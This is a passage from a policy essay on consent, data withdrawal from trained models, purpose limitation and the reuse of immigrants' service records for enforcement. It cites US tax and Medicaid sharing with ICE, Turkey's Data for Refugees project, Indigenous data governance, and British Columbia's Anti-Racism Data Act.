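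FHIBE met some of the conditions for consent by excluding people. Its materials were only in English, and participants had to show that they understood the language by correctly answering at least two of three multiple-choice questions (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The project also excluded children, adults whose disability or illness could make it hard to protect themselves from abuse, and residents of four US states, including California and Illinois.

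These rules are understandable for a public collection of photographs. They helped protect participants, since Sony could not guarantee their anonymity. But a settlement agency that copied the English test would exclude many of the clients it most needs to represent. The agency would do better to pay for translation and interpreters.

FHIBE's rules on withdrawal are a better model. Participants can ask Sony to delete some or all of their data at any time and keep their payment. Sony has committed to handling requests within 30 days. It then publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Xiang and colleagues also promise to replace withdrawn images where possible to preserve the dataset's diversity. The agency could not do that for the six people in the small town, because nobody could replace them.

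### Why withdrawal is hard after training

FHIBE avoids much of the difficulty of withdrawal because its rules allow testing but almost no training. If a participant withdraws, testers can delete that person's record and recalculate the score. Even so, participants had to accept that withdrawing could not affect publications or technology that others had already derived from their data.

Pistilli and Trevelin explain that data used to train a model continue to influence its internal numbers after the person they came from withdraws consent. They add that removing this influence is technically hard and perhaps impossible at a large scale.

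When a client withdraws consent, the effect of her record cannot simply be subtracted from a trained model, because the record changed the starting point for every later training step. Suppose a model consists of a single number, rather than the billions in a large model. The number starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards the record's own value. Three clients' records have the values 4, 0 and 8, so the number goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 4.5. The first client now withdraws. Her record originally added 2, but subtracting 2 from the final number gives 2.5, while a model trained without her record would have ended at 4.

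When a client withdraws her consent, the most reliable solution is to retrain the model without her record. Pistilli and Trevelin think that some effects of the record may remain even then. That seems too pessimistic if the developer starts from scratch and discards everything the old model produced. But they are right that cost is a major barrier, and a company is unlikely to retrain a large language model for one client.

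The agency's referral tool could be much smaller. A simple model trained on 12,000 sets of intake answers might take only minutes to retrain. If the developer had adapted an existing language model to the agency's case notes, it could return to the original model and repeat only the adaptation. In these cases, whether withdrawal works depends largely on whether the contract requires the developer to retrain the model and replace every copy in use. The developer also needs continued access to the other clients' records, which makes it harder to delete them soon after training.

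Developers can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by dividing the records among several models and combining their suggestions. With ten models, each would be trained on the records of 1,200 clients, and a withdrawal would require retraining only one. But each model's training data would include only about six Tigrinya speakers, too few for it to learn much about what they need. Differential privacy would limit each record's influence from the start, but the model would likewise learn little about the needs of small groups.

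An agency could delete a client's record from its training files as soon as she withdraws consent, and retrain the tool every three months. Until the next retraining, her record would still have some influence on the model. Before she consents, the agency should tell her about this delay and that it cannot undo referrals the tool has already suggested to other people.

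## Purpose limits and the reuse of service data for enforcement

Suppose a client gives an agency her address so that it can send her an English class timetable. Two years later, an immigration officer uses the address to find and deport her. This can happen even if the agency collected the address lawfully and nobody broke into its database.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use data collected for one purpose for another, incompatible one. It is easily confused with security, confidentiality and consent. Security keeps out people who have no right to see the data, and confidentiality limits who has that right, but neither stops an officer with permission to see a client's data from using it for an incompatible purpose. Consent covers the uses the client agreed to, whereas purpose limitation applies even when the agency relied on another legal basis and never asked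 her.

The word "incompatible" is open to interpretation. The GDPR requires organisations to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned and what safeguards exist. The invented agency's referral tool is itself a second use of its clients' intake answers, but it does fairly well on this test because suggesting services to future clients is close to the original purpose. Using those answers to find people to deport does badly on almost every point. However, the GDPR also allows a government to override the test with a necessary and proportionate law.

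Under Canada's federal Privacy Act, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) may use personal information only for the purpose for which it was collected or for a consistent use, with some exceptions. IRCC may disclose information if another Act of Parliament authorises it, if a court orders it, or if certain investigative bodies ask in writing in order to enforce a law. IRCC promises to get settlement clients' consent before any other use of their information, but the Privacy Act permits these disclosures without consent.

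### How data reach a new user

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing exception | An agency starts using a legal permission it had ignored | American tax records |
| A new agreement or notice | Officials open a new channel under powers they say they already have | American health insurance and cash aid records |
| A new law | The legislature widens what agencies may share | Canada's Bill C-12 |
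| A court order | A court makes an organisation hand over particular records | A homeless shelter in New York |
| A funder's demand | An organisation risks losing its money if it refuses | American food aid and legal aid |

The United States has used most of these routes since 2025. In March of that year, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with each other. The stated aim was to stop waste, fraud and abuse.

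### Tax records

American law has kept tax returns confidential since the 1970s, after President Nixon's White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list". One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give some information to officials who are personally working on a criminal investigation. They have to ask in writing, supply the taxpayer's name and address, and explain why the information is relevant. For years, a request for only an address was invalid under IRS guidance.

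In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the last known addresses of people under criminal investigation for failing to leave after a final removal order. FedScoop reported that the signing led the acting IRS commissioner to leave. Immigrant organisations had already sued, but they lost. Judge Edwards (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, explained that the exception to taxpayer confidentiality covers addresses if the request is valid. The IRS had changed its reading of a law that already allowed such disclosures.

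In June 2025 ICE asked the IRS for addresses for over 1.2 million records. The IRS checked the requests with an automated process and gave ICE 47,289 records, under 4 per cent of the number requested. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes how badly the process worked. To decide whether ICE had supplied an address, the software looked for any five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code. It therefore accepted entries such as "failed to provide" followed by a non-existent code. It also rejected some possible matches because one record had "AVENUE" and the other had "AVE".

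The inspector general also found that ICE had not met the required safeguarding standards before it signed the agreement. Problems found in a 2023 review were still unresolved when the data was transferred, and ICE's plan for fixing them had no completion date.

The number of unlawful disclosures is disputed. The IRS estimated that less than 5 per cent of the records, or fewer than about 2,400, involved an incomplete address. The trial judge said the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell, 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). The IRS and the judge seem to have counted different things. The IRS looked for addresses that were obviously incomplete. But when ICE supplied a taxpayer number, the software matched the number and name without checking the address, although the law requires ICE to provide one.

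The judge had already blocked the sharing in November 2025, and an appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. The government complained that the block hindered criminal investigations. "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," wrote Judge Cornelia Pillard (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The appeals ruling is consistent with the February ruling, which dealt with the agreement as written, not with how the IRS carried it out. ICE has said it won't use the addresses while the lawsuits continue.

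### Medicaid records

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has about 79 million members. From at least 2013, ICE's policy was not to use their data for immigration enforcement. People who enrolled were explicitly told so, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*.

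The agency that runs Medicaid began sharing data with ICE in June 2025 and signed an agreement the next month. In August Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of data from the states that had sued. He found that the government had not properly explained why it was abandoning its old policy, and the government then wrote an explanation.

In December, in *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), Judge Chhabria found the explanation sufficient for ICE to obtain the address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid number and immigration status of people living in the country unlawfully. He relied partly on a statute under which any federal record of a non-citizen's identity and location "shall be made available" on request to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE. The federal Privacy Act was little help to these people because it protects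 only citizens and permanent residents. In the 22 states, ICE still could not obtain anyone's medical records or any data about people living in the country lawfully.

Medicaid officials broke that limit almost at once, in January 2026, when they improperly sent ICE data about millions of people. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* describes court filings that say ICE passed the data to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir runs an app called ELITE that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. The app drew on Medicaid data and gave each address a "confidence score", according to a report by the news site 404 Media, summarised in Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026). Palantir told NPR that the improperly shared dataset had been purged.

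In April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' Medicaid data for enforcement until Judge Chhabria clarified the order, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. At a hearing on 3 September, Chhabria said ICE could not have data about people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was less sure about people with temporary permission to stay, such as those who arrived as children and have a reprieve from deportation. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told both sides to agree on the order's scope.

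An "immigration status" field is hard to use because status changes, some categories are ambiguous, and a Medicaid file may show a person's status only as it was when they enrolled. People who have since gained legal status could still be on a list for deportation.

### Food aid, cash aid and legal aid

In early 2026 the federal agriculture department also threatened to stop paying states to run the food stamp programme unless they handed over data on millions of recipients. A judge blocked it from doing this to 22 states, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Trump administration cannot force states to supply food stamp data*.

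Non-profits are in a weaker position than states, which have other money and an attorney general who can sue. A small legal clinic may have to close before it wins in court. Schwenk (2026), in *Trump Admin Urges Legal Aid Groups to Give Up Migrant Children's Sensitive Data*, reports that legal aid groups representing migrant children in immigration court had not been paid since December 2025. The government, which pays for their work, was demanding confidential data about the children's cases. Advocates say that handing it over would breach lawyer-client confidentiality. It could also help the government lawyers who argue for deporting the same children.

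In June 2026 a court set aside an expanded DHS database for checking citizenship and immigration status, after finding that the government had created it unlawfully (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). The government asked the Supreme Court in September to suspend the ruling, after two lower courts had refused.

The health department instead used a "routine use" notice for records of cash aid to poor families. US agencies can publish these notices to announce a new way of disclosing records, which is supposed to be compatible with the original purpose. From 11 August 2026 the department could share data about current and former recipients and members of their households with DHS, other agencies and private bodies for "program integrity reviews or projects", according to the complaint in *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health and Human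 Services* (2026).

Non-profits argued that HHS's plan to share aid recipients' information had no legal basis. A New York judge refused to block it because the non-profits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The ruling did not settle whether the plan was lawful. New York and other states brought a separate case. In August they expanded it to cover an earlier data transfer in September 2025, as Gil (2026) explains in *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families*.

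Courts can also force disclosure. In November 2026 a federal judge ordered New York City to comply with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026).

### The case for sharing, and the case against

One of the US government's two main reasons for sharing service data is programme integrity, which means making sure that only eligible people receive benefits. A DHS spokeswoman told CBS News that the aim was to keep people without legal status from receiving Medicaid (*ICE can access some Medicaid information*, 2026). Taxpayers have an interest in this, and comparing records is often the only practical way to check eligibility.

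But checking eligibility is a poor reason to give addresses to officers who make arrests. The Medicaid agency could send DHS a list of doubtful cases, get back each person's status, and correct its own records. Some people without legal status are also properly in the data because Medicaid pays for their emergency care, as KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* notes, so their presence is not a sign of fraud.

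The other reason is that DHS needs to find people to enforce immigration law. Non-citizens usually have to give the government their address anyway. ICE argued that reliance on the old policy by people living in the country unlawfully deserves "little to no weight." This argument is stronger, and a judge who was otherwise quite critical of the government accepted it for basic Medicaid data.

California's attorney general replied that people had enrolled on the understanding that the state would use their data only to run the programme. Someone who signed up for cancer treatment in 2019 can't undo that decision if the rules later change, so even a lawful change can be unfair to people who have already handed over their details. Such a change may also be self-defeating if it keeps sick people, or the citizens they live with, away from doctors.

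A government could reasonably enforce immigration law more strictly without using health and settlement records to do so. Enforcement staff would have fewer addresses, but people could keep using services without weighing each visit against the risk of arrest.

### Schools in England and Bill C-12 in Canada

In autumn 2016 the Department for Education began asking schools in England to record pupils' nationality and country of birth in the school census, though parents could refuse. Ministers said they wanted to understand how migration affected schools. But under an agreement from 2015, the department was already giving the Home Office some pupils' details for immigration enforcement, and the agreement listed nationality among the data the department would share once schools had collected it.

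After protests, the department took nationality out of the agreement in October 2016 and promised not to share the answers. Campaigners still urged parents not to answer, and the department dropped the questions in 2018. It continued to share other details, such as addresses. The parents' distrust seems reasonable, because an address is more useful than a nationality for finding a family.

Canada's Bill C-12, which became law in March 2026, lets the immigration department (IRCC) use personal information from one of its programmes in another. It also lets IRCC share people's identity, immigration status and immigration documents with other federal bodies and with provinces under written agreements. A province needs IRCC's written consent before it passes the information to a foreign government.

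The power to share outside IRCC does not mention intake answers or records of settlement services, so it is much narrower than what happened with Medicaid. Its effect depends on what data the recipients already hold. A province that receives someone's current immigration status could match it with its own health or welfare records, which would reveal that status to staff who had never asked about it.

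### Whether people stay away

Finding out how many people actually avoid a service because it shares their data is harder than finding people who say they would.

The US Census Bureau's warning that a citizenship question would deter people from responding came from research on attitudes. In 2019 the bureau tested the question on about 480,000 households, a random half of which received forms that included it. Overall response rates did not differ significantly, but response was slightly lower with the question in some areas with many Hispanic residents or non-citizens. The attitudes research therefore seems to have overstated the effect on the whole population, but was partly right about the groups of most concern. The test measured whether households replied, but a household that replies can still leave someone out.

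Survey respondents can also report what they have already done. In a 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of harming a future application for permanent residence. Such reports are better evidence than stated intentions, but people may misremember, and some may not have been eligible for the benefit.

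The strongest evidence comes from records of what people did. The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied Secure Communities, a programme that checked the fingerprints of people booked into local jails against immigration records. The programme reached different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013, so Alsan and Yang could compare counties before and after it began. Hispanic citizens became less likely to use food stamps and subsidised health insurance, although nobody could deport them. They probably feared drawing attention to relatives or friends.

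None of this directly measures the effect of sharing tax or health records. In the tax case, a lawyer told the appeals court that an organisation could not provide its core services because of the policy's effect on its clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*, but this was one side's argument and included no measurement. Reuse for enforcement probably keeps some people away, and the effect is probably small across a whole population and much larger among immigrants and their families. Any estimate of the effect of a single agreement would be a guess.

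### How avoidance lowers representation

People who avoid a service are missing from its data. If 15 of the invented agency's 60 Tigrinya speakers stopped coming, the margin of error in a test of the referral tool would rise from about 7.6 to 8.8 percentage points. As with clients who refuse consent, the bigger problem is that these 15 may differ from those who still come. They might have a relative without legal status, for example, and need a lawyer more than an English class.

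Avoidance is also harder to measure than refusal, because an agency can count the clients who refuse consent but has no list of the people who never came. Suppose 20 new Tigrinya speakers came last year and 12 came this year, while the number of other new clients fell by 10 per cent. The agency might have expected 18, so perhaps six are missing. But if the expected number was 18, 12 or fewer would come by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

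Some people keep using a service but tell staff less. A client might give a friend's address, leave her husband off the form or avoid explaining how she entered the country. The dataset would still have the right number of Tigrinya speakers, but the tool might suggest services in the wrong town or miss that she needs legal help. A developer who saw fewer requests for legal advice in the records could easily conclude that fewer clients needed it, when in fact they were afraid to ask.

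An agency that wants representative data therefore has both a practical and an ethical reason to limit reuse. The practical reason holds even if the data is never reused, because people respond to what they believe an agency will do, as the Rohingya refugees who went into hiding did.

### Which safeguards survive a change of government

A safeguard against reuse has to work when the people in charge want to reuse the data, so the good intentions of those in charge today are weak evidence that it will.

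| Safeguard | What a new government must do to get round it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A promise | Announce a new policy, and perhaps explain it | Clients may rely on something no court will enforce |
| A contract | Renegotiate it or withhold funding | Binds only those who signed it |
| A statutory bar | Change the law, find an exception or break the law | Courts may act only after the data have moved |
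| Early deletion | Find another copy | The agency also loses the data |
| Not recording status | Collect it again or infer it | The agency cannot compare errors by status |

The government kept the Medicaid promise for more than a decade, then abandoned it over about six months. The court allowed the government to break the promise as long as it gave reasons. True promises are still worth making, but a settlement worker should not tell a client that the government "will never" see her file.

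A contract can forbid a developer from sharing the hypothetical agency's records or using them for anything except the referral tool. This helps against a company that wants to sell the data, but it offers much less protection against the government, because IRCC writes the funding agreements and the agency needs the money.

The tax law gave much better protection than a promise, even though it failed to stop the IRS from disclosing 47,289 records. It gave the courts clear conditions to enforce, and officials who wilfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties. In the Medicaid case, the statutes mostly helped DHS. A law that only labels data "confidential" may therefore give little protection if another law requires agencies to share them. A better law would explicitly address immigration enforcement and explicitly override other powers to share data.

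Early deletion does not depend on anyone's good behaviour later. If the agency closed 2,000 files a year and kept addresses for 21 years, as IRCC may, it would hold addresses for 42,000 former clients. If it deleted them after one year, it would hold 2,000. The agency would have to delete on a routine schedule, since destroying records after a subpoena arrives may be a crime. It would also have to find any copies in a developer's backups, and IRCC would still have its own records. Any model trained on the deleted records would also remain, and a model that predicts who is about to lose their home could interest a landlord or an enforcement agency.

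Services can reduce the risk of misuse by recording less about their clients. A service that has to check eligibility could look at a client's document and record "eligible" instead of her exact immigration status. Recording less would help most at services open to everyone, such as food banks, which may not need to ask about status at all. It would help less at a federally funded settlement agency, because the client number the agency sends to IRCC links directly to the client's immigration file.

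If the agency leaves out status, it also can't check whether its tool works worse for refugees than for other immigrants. For a referral tool, this limitation seems acceptable when status is uncertain or could lead to deportation. The agency can still compare how well the tool works for speakers of different languages, though language can also hint at where someone comes from.

Officers do not always need a name or an address for enforcement. If the agency published a table showing that six Tigrinya speakers live in one small town, officers looking for Eritreans would know to start there.

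## Group harm, community control and secure access

A table showing that six Tigrinya speakers in a town have used an agency identifies nobody, and all six may have agreed to be counted. It could still lead officers to a seventh who has never used the agency. This is group harm, which occurs when someone uses findings from data against a whole group, including people whose records are not in the data. Anonymity and individual consent do little to prevent it.

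Suppose the invented agency publishes that 12 of its 60 Tigrinya speakers (20 per cent) missed a rent payment last year, compared with 10 per cent of its other clients. A landlord reads this and stops renting to Tigrinya speakers. This harms all 60, including the 48 who missed no payments. If one of the 60 had refused consent, the published rate would still have been about 19 or 20 per cent. Differential privacy would not help much, because it hides individuals but leaves the group's pattern visible.

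But the agency could use the same figure to argue for rent support. Keeping the figure secret would protect Tigrinya speakers from the landlord but also hide their problem from anyone who might help.

### Phone records of refugees in Turkey

By 2017 Turkey had received over 3 million refugees, more than any other country. In 2018 the phone company Türk Telekom, with a Turkish university and the national research council, opened a competition called the Data for Refugees challenge. It gave approved researchers call and text records from all of 2017 for 992,457 customers, as Salah, Pentland and colleagues (2018) explain in *Data for Refugees*. The company tagged 184,949 of these customers as refugees.

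| Dataset | What researchers could see | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between phone masts | Calls and texts per hour, and how many involved a refugee-tagged number | Totals only |
| Detailed movements | The masts that a random sample of customers used over two weeks | A new sample and new codes every two weeks |
| Broad movements | Where a random sample of customers went during the whole year | Location only by district, of which there were 1,025 |

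The tag covered anyone with an ID number for refugees and foreigners, a Syrian passport or a special refugee tariff, so some tagged customers were not refugees. The organisers thought this protected people because nobody could be certain that a given record belonged to a refugee. They had planned to add random errors to the tags but decided they were already noisy enough. This uncertainty may protect an individual a little, but it hardly hides a pattern across thousands of people.

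The company removed names, phone numbers and the content of messages. A committee with members from universities, government ministries and non-governmental organisations had to approve each project. Researchers had to destroy the data afterwards. They also needed the committee's approval before publishing, and the committee could ask for changes or block a report.

These safeguards protected individuals fairly well, although Salah and colleagues go too far in saying that nobody could identify a person from the data. Someone who knew which districts a man had visited on several dates might be able to pick out his record for the year. The safeguards protected groups much less. The mast data showed where refugees made calls at each hour of the day, which could help a mob or a police force find the neighbourhoods where refugees were, even without names.

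The publication rules had a similar weakness. If a report was too sensitive to publish, the committee and the researchers could decide to share it directly with the authorities. Turper (2023) warns in *Big Data in Migration Research* that police may want to know whether refugees are obeying limits on their movement, and that tools built for aid can end up serving migration control. *Combining Twitter and Mobile Phone Data to Observe Border-Rush (2024)* used phone data to study migrants' movements when Turkey's border with Europe opened. The same method could help an aid agency decide where to send food or a border force decide where to send guards.

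Customers had agreed to research use in a mandatory contract when they bought their phone line. Vinck, Pham and Salah (2019), two of whom helped organise the challenge, acknowledge in *"Do no harm" in the age of Big Data* that informed consent is largely absent from this kind of data. They say refugees took part in decisions through the committee, but the description of the challenge lists only academics, officials and NGOs, so it is hard to tell how much say refugees had.

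Most of the claimed benefits were new knowledge. According to the Migration Data Portal, the UN's data innovation initiative, Global Pulse, worked with UNHCR to measure how segregated refugees were from the people around them. *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows (2021)* describes other studies of refugees' health, education and living conditions. One found that the presence and integration of refugees affected political outcomes. A politician could cite that finding as a reason to help refugees settle or to keep them out.

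The data also had gaps. Türk Telekom had about a quarter of the mobile market, and only 25 per cent of the refugee-tagged customers were registered as women. Some women probably used phones registered to men, but a service planned from these records could easily overlook women who rarely used a phone.

Vinck and colleagues do not report that anyone used the findings against refugees, so the criticism concerns a risk rather than a documented harm. The risk still seems serious because the people who judged it included officials of the government that controlled where refugees could live, and most of the refugees knew nothing about it.

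### Indigenous control over data

Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest alternative, in which the group decides what happens to data about it. In Canada, many First Nations follow the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. According to the BC Children's Hospital Research Institute, a committee running a health survey of First Nations and Inuit created these principles because no law protected a community's interest in its information.

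According to a fact sheet from the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022), which looks after the principles, ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, just as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of a project, from the first question to the final report. Access means that a First Nation can see data about itself, no matter who holds them. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles much easier to enforce.

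The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply similar ideas to Indigenous peoples around the world. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data easy to find and reuse. A dataset could meet the FAIR principles and still benefit a mining company more than the people who live on the land it describes.

In New Zealand, Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) set out a *Māori Data Governance Model* for public agencies. It calls for changes in leadership, policy and law so that Māori can exercise authority over Māori data. It also calls for investment in a data system outside the public sector, so that tribes (iwi) and the smaller kinship groups within them (hapū) can control their own data.

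Some community control of data already exists in New Zealand. After problems with Māori data in the 2013 and 2018 censuses, iwi (tribal) leaders made an agreement with the national statistics office. Results from the 2023 census then appeared on Te Whata, a platform that iwi designed and run. RNZ (2024) reports that this was the first release of census data on a platform the government did not own. The government's commitment is weaker elsewhere. Its guidance says agencies sharing personal information should "consider" how their practices reflect Māori rights, which leaves the decision with the agency.

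A person may disagree with her community's decision. If a First Nation approves a study, a member may still not want researchers to read her health record. It makes sense to require both the community's approval and her consent, so that either the community or the member can stop the use of her record. The case is harder when she wants to join a study that her nation has refused.

### Te Hiku Media's speech data

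Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has collected representative data while keeping control of it. The station wanted software that turns spoken Māori into text. It first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud, then ran a public campaign to reach children, middle-aged people and people learning Māori as a second language. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to *NVIDIA's Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

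Te Hiku holds the recordings under a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and may use them only to benefit Māori. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to *The Spinoff's Reclaiming the future*.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who work at the station, report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the software's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate, which compares the software's mistakes with the number of words spoken, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Te Hiku also switched to a newer type of model over the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

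Community control mattered most when a new version scored better overall but got worse at a regional accent. Many Māori speakers pronounce "wh" like an English "f", though native speakers in the north often say "h". Earlier versions had handled both, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The station's language specialists noticed the error in the transcripts, and Te Hiku held back the release.

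The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to link the sound "h" too closely to the letter. They added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and reduced the overall error rate further. Because that rate had already fallen in the faulty version, checking it alone would not have revealed the fault.

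Te Hiku had advantages that few organisations share. It had been archiving its broadcasts since 1990, it answers to five local tribes, and nine of the 11 people on its data science project are Indigenous. People may also be prouder to record their language than to share an account of an eviction. The case is good evidence that community control and representative data can support each other, but weaker evidence that they would do so for settlement records.

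### British Columbia's Anti-Racism Data Act

British Columbia's *Anti-Racism Data Act* (2022) combines collecting data about race with consulting the people the data describes. Public bodies may collect personal information to find and remove systemic racism. They must tell people that answering is voluntary, and they can't withhold a service from someone who refuses unless they need the information to provide it. They may also reuse their existing information for this purpose if they first publish a notice, so the Act does not always require consent.

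The Act also requires the province's director of statistics to consider how to prevent "community harm", which it defines as racism, stereotyping, stigmatisation or other harm to which a group is likely to be exposed. An advisory committee reviews statistics before publication. The director must also consult Indigenous governing bodies that ask to take part, and then seek their consent. If they refuse, the director can go ahead but must give them reasons.

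British Columbia's main data collection so far was a survey in 2023. The province posted invitations to 1.3 million households, offered the survey in 15 languages and paid 80 community organisations up to $2,500 each to promote it. About 204,000 people responded, according to the *Government of British Columbia's Anti-Racism Data Act Progress Report*. Some of the community organisations said people were reluctant to respond because the survey was long and personal and because they did not trust the government.

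The *Government of British Columbia's BC Demographic Survey Technical Report* compares the respondents with the 2021 census:

| Group | Difference from its census share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immigrants | +9.8 |
| Chinese | +5.5 |
| Non-permanent residents | −1.2 |
| First Nations | −1.5 |
| South Asian | −3.1 |
| Personal income of $10,000 to under $30,000 | −10.7 |
| High school diploma as highest qualification | −14.1 |

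The province never aimed to match the population, and it deliberately sent more invitations to areas with many racialized residents (roughly, "visible minorities" in Canadian statistics). This helps to explain the high share of immigrants, but it does not justify the small share of people with low incomes, who probably depend most on public services.

Community control can reduce representation, as the First Nations result shows. Each nation decided whether to promote the survey, and many chose to focus on other priorities. In the North Coast region, the First Nations share of respondents was 13.8 percentage points below the census figure. A government that respects a nation's right to decline has to accept some gaps like this. It could ask whether a different survey would be more useful to that nation, but it should not try to close the gap by collecting the data some other way.

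In 2025 the province reported that research under the Act had found racialized workers earned significantly less than white workers in nine of 26 occupation groups, even after accounting for age, gender, education and being born in Canada, according to ILR Today. ILR Today also reports that the province's anti-racism action plan for 2026–28 draws partly on data collected under the Act.

The Government of British Columbia's *Understanding career movement for Indigenous and racialized employees* (2026) examines the province's own staff. Between 2020 and 2024, the racialized share of external hires rose from 26.8 to 36.2 per cent, while the Indigenous share fell from 5.8 to 4.7 per cent. The staff surveys behind these figures record people only as "Indigenous" or "racialized", so nobody can tell which groups within those categories gained or lost. The Anti-Racism Data Committee (2026) called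 the result an incomplete picture and urged the government to collect more detailed data.

Four years after the Act passed, it has led to a large survey and several findings, but there is little evidence yet that services have become fairer. The government must appoint someone to review the Act's effectiveness by 30 June 2027.

### Whether community control suits newcomers

First Nations and iwi have their own institutions, and their claims to control their data rest on rights they held before the state existed and, in many cases, on treaties. Newcomers to Canada have no shared authority of this kind. A Syrian engineer, a Filipino nurse and a Tigrinya-speaking refugee may have little in common except that they arrived recently. A national newcomers' council that claimed to own all their data would have a weak mandate.

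Giving control to each language group may not be easier, because a language group can be divided too. Tigrinya speakers come from Eritrea and from Ethiopia's Tigray region, where Eritrean troops fought in a war from 2020 to 2022. Some refugees fear people with links to the government they fled. A woman who has left a violent husband may fear an elder who knows his family more than a civil servant she has never met.

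Applying OCAP's principle of possession could be dangerous here. If the agency handed its files on 60 Tigrinya speakers to a local Tigrinya association, the association's volunteers would be among the people most able to recognise each client. Its leaders might also be unable to speak for Tigrinya speakers who avoid it.

Other parts of these models transfer better. An agency can ask whether a project benefits the people in the data, let them challenge the categories it uses and, before publishing a finding, ask them what harm it could cause. None of this requires anyone in the community to see a client's record. But the agency should not call this "community control" if it keeps the final decision.

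### Advisory panels

Community advice usually comes from an advisory panel, whose members can notice risks that an analyst would miss. For example, a Tigrinya speaker might see at once that publishing a count for one town could help someone find a particular family. Panel members can also object to a project's purpose, which a technical review may not cover.

British Columbia's committee has had some influence on what the province publishes. It recommended revisions to the 2026 report to prevent harm to communities (Government of British Columbia, 2026), but the announcement does not describe them, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

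Critics object that panels are often unrepresentative, powerless or both. If the invented agency chose eight of its 12,000 clients at random, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of including any Tigrinya speakers. If it reserved two seats for them, and 45 of the 60 Tigrinya speakers came from Eritrea and 15 from Ethiopia, a random draw would fill both seats with people from Eritrea 56 per cent of the time. In practice, the people who volunteer are likely to have good English, free time and secure legal status.

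The power of such bodies varies a lot:

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Refugees committee | Academics, ministries and NGOs | Refuse access to data and block publication |
| British Columbia's committee | Up to 11 people whom a minister appoints, most of them racialized | Give advice and review statistics |
| Indigenous governing bodies in British Columbia | Bodies that represent Indigenous peoples | Refuse consent, though the province may proceed with reasons |
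| Te Hiku's language specialists | Two or three staff members | Hold back a model until the team fixes it |

The Data for Refugees committee had more formal power than British Columbia's, although refugees may have had little say in it. Power and representation are separate problems. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients sat on the advisory council and objected to the fraud model, but the city piloted it anyway.

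This criticism is a reason to improve panels rather than go without them, because without a panel the agency and the developer would decide alone. A panel that can stop a project is much more useful than one that can only comment. An agency that won't give a panel that power could at least publish the panel's advice and explain why it disagreed. Clients who are afraid of other panel members also need a private way to raise concerns.

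### Secure research environments

A panel can help decide whether a project should go ahead, but researchers may still need detailed records to carry it out. A secure research environment lets approved users analyse records without taking them away. Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a set of five checks on a project's risk. Statistics Canada applies similar checks to its Longitudinal Immigration Database, according to *Statistics Canada's Longitudinal Immigration Database (IMDB) Technical Report, 2022*.

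| Check | Question | Statistics Canada's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | It reviews every linkage between datasets, which must serve a public good |
| Safe people | Can we trust these users? | Researchers need the status of "deemed" employees |
| Safe settings | Can users copy the records? | They work at its headquarters or in secure centres, including centres at 29 universities |
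| Safe data | How easily could users identify someone? | It removes names, social insurance numbers, exact birth dates and landing dates |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | Its staff vet all results and apply rounding and minimum group sizes |

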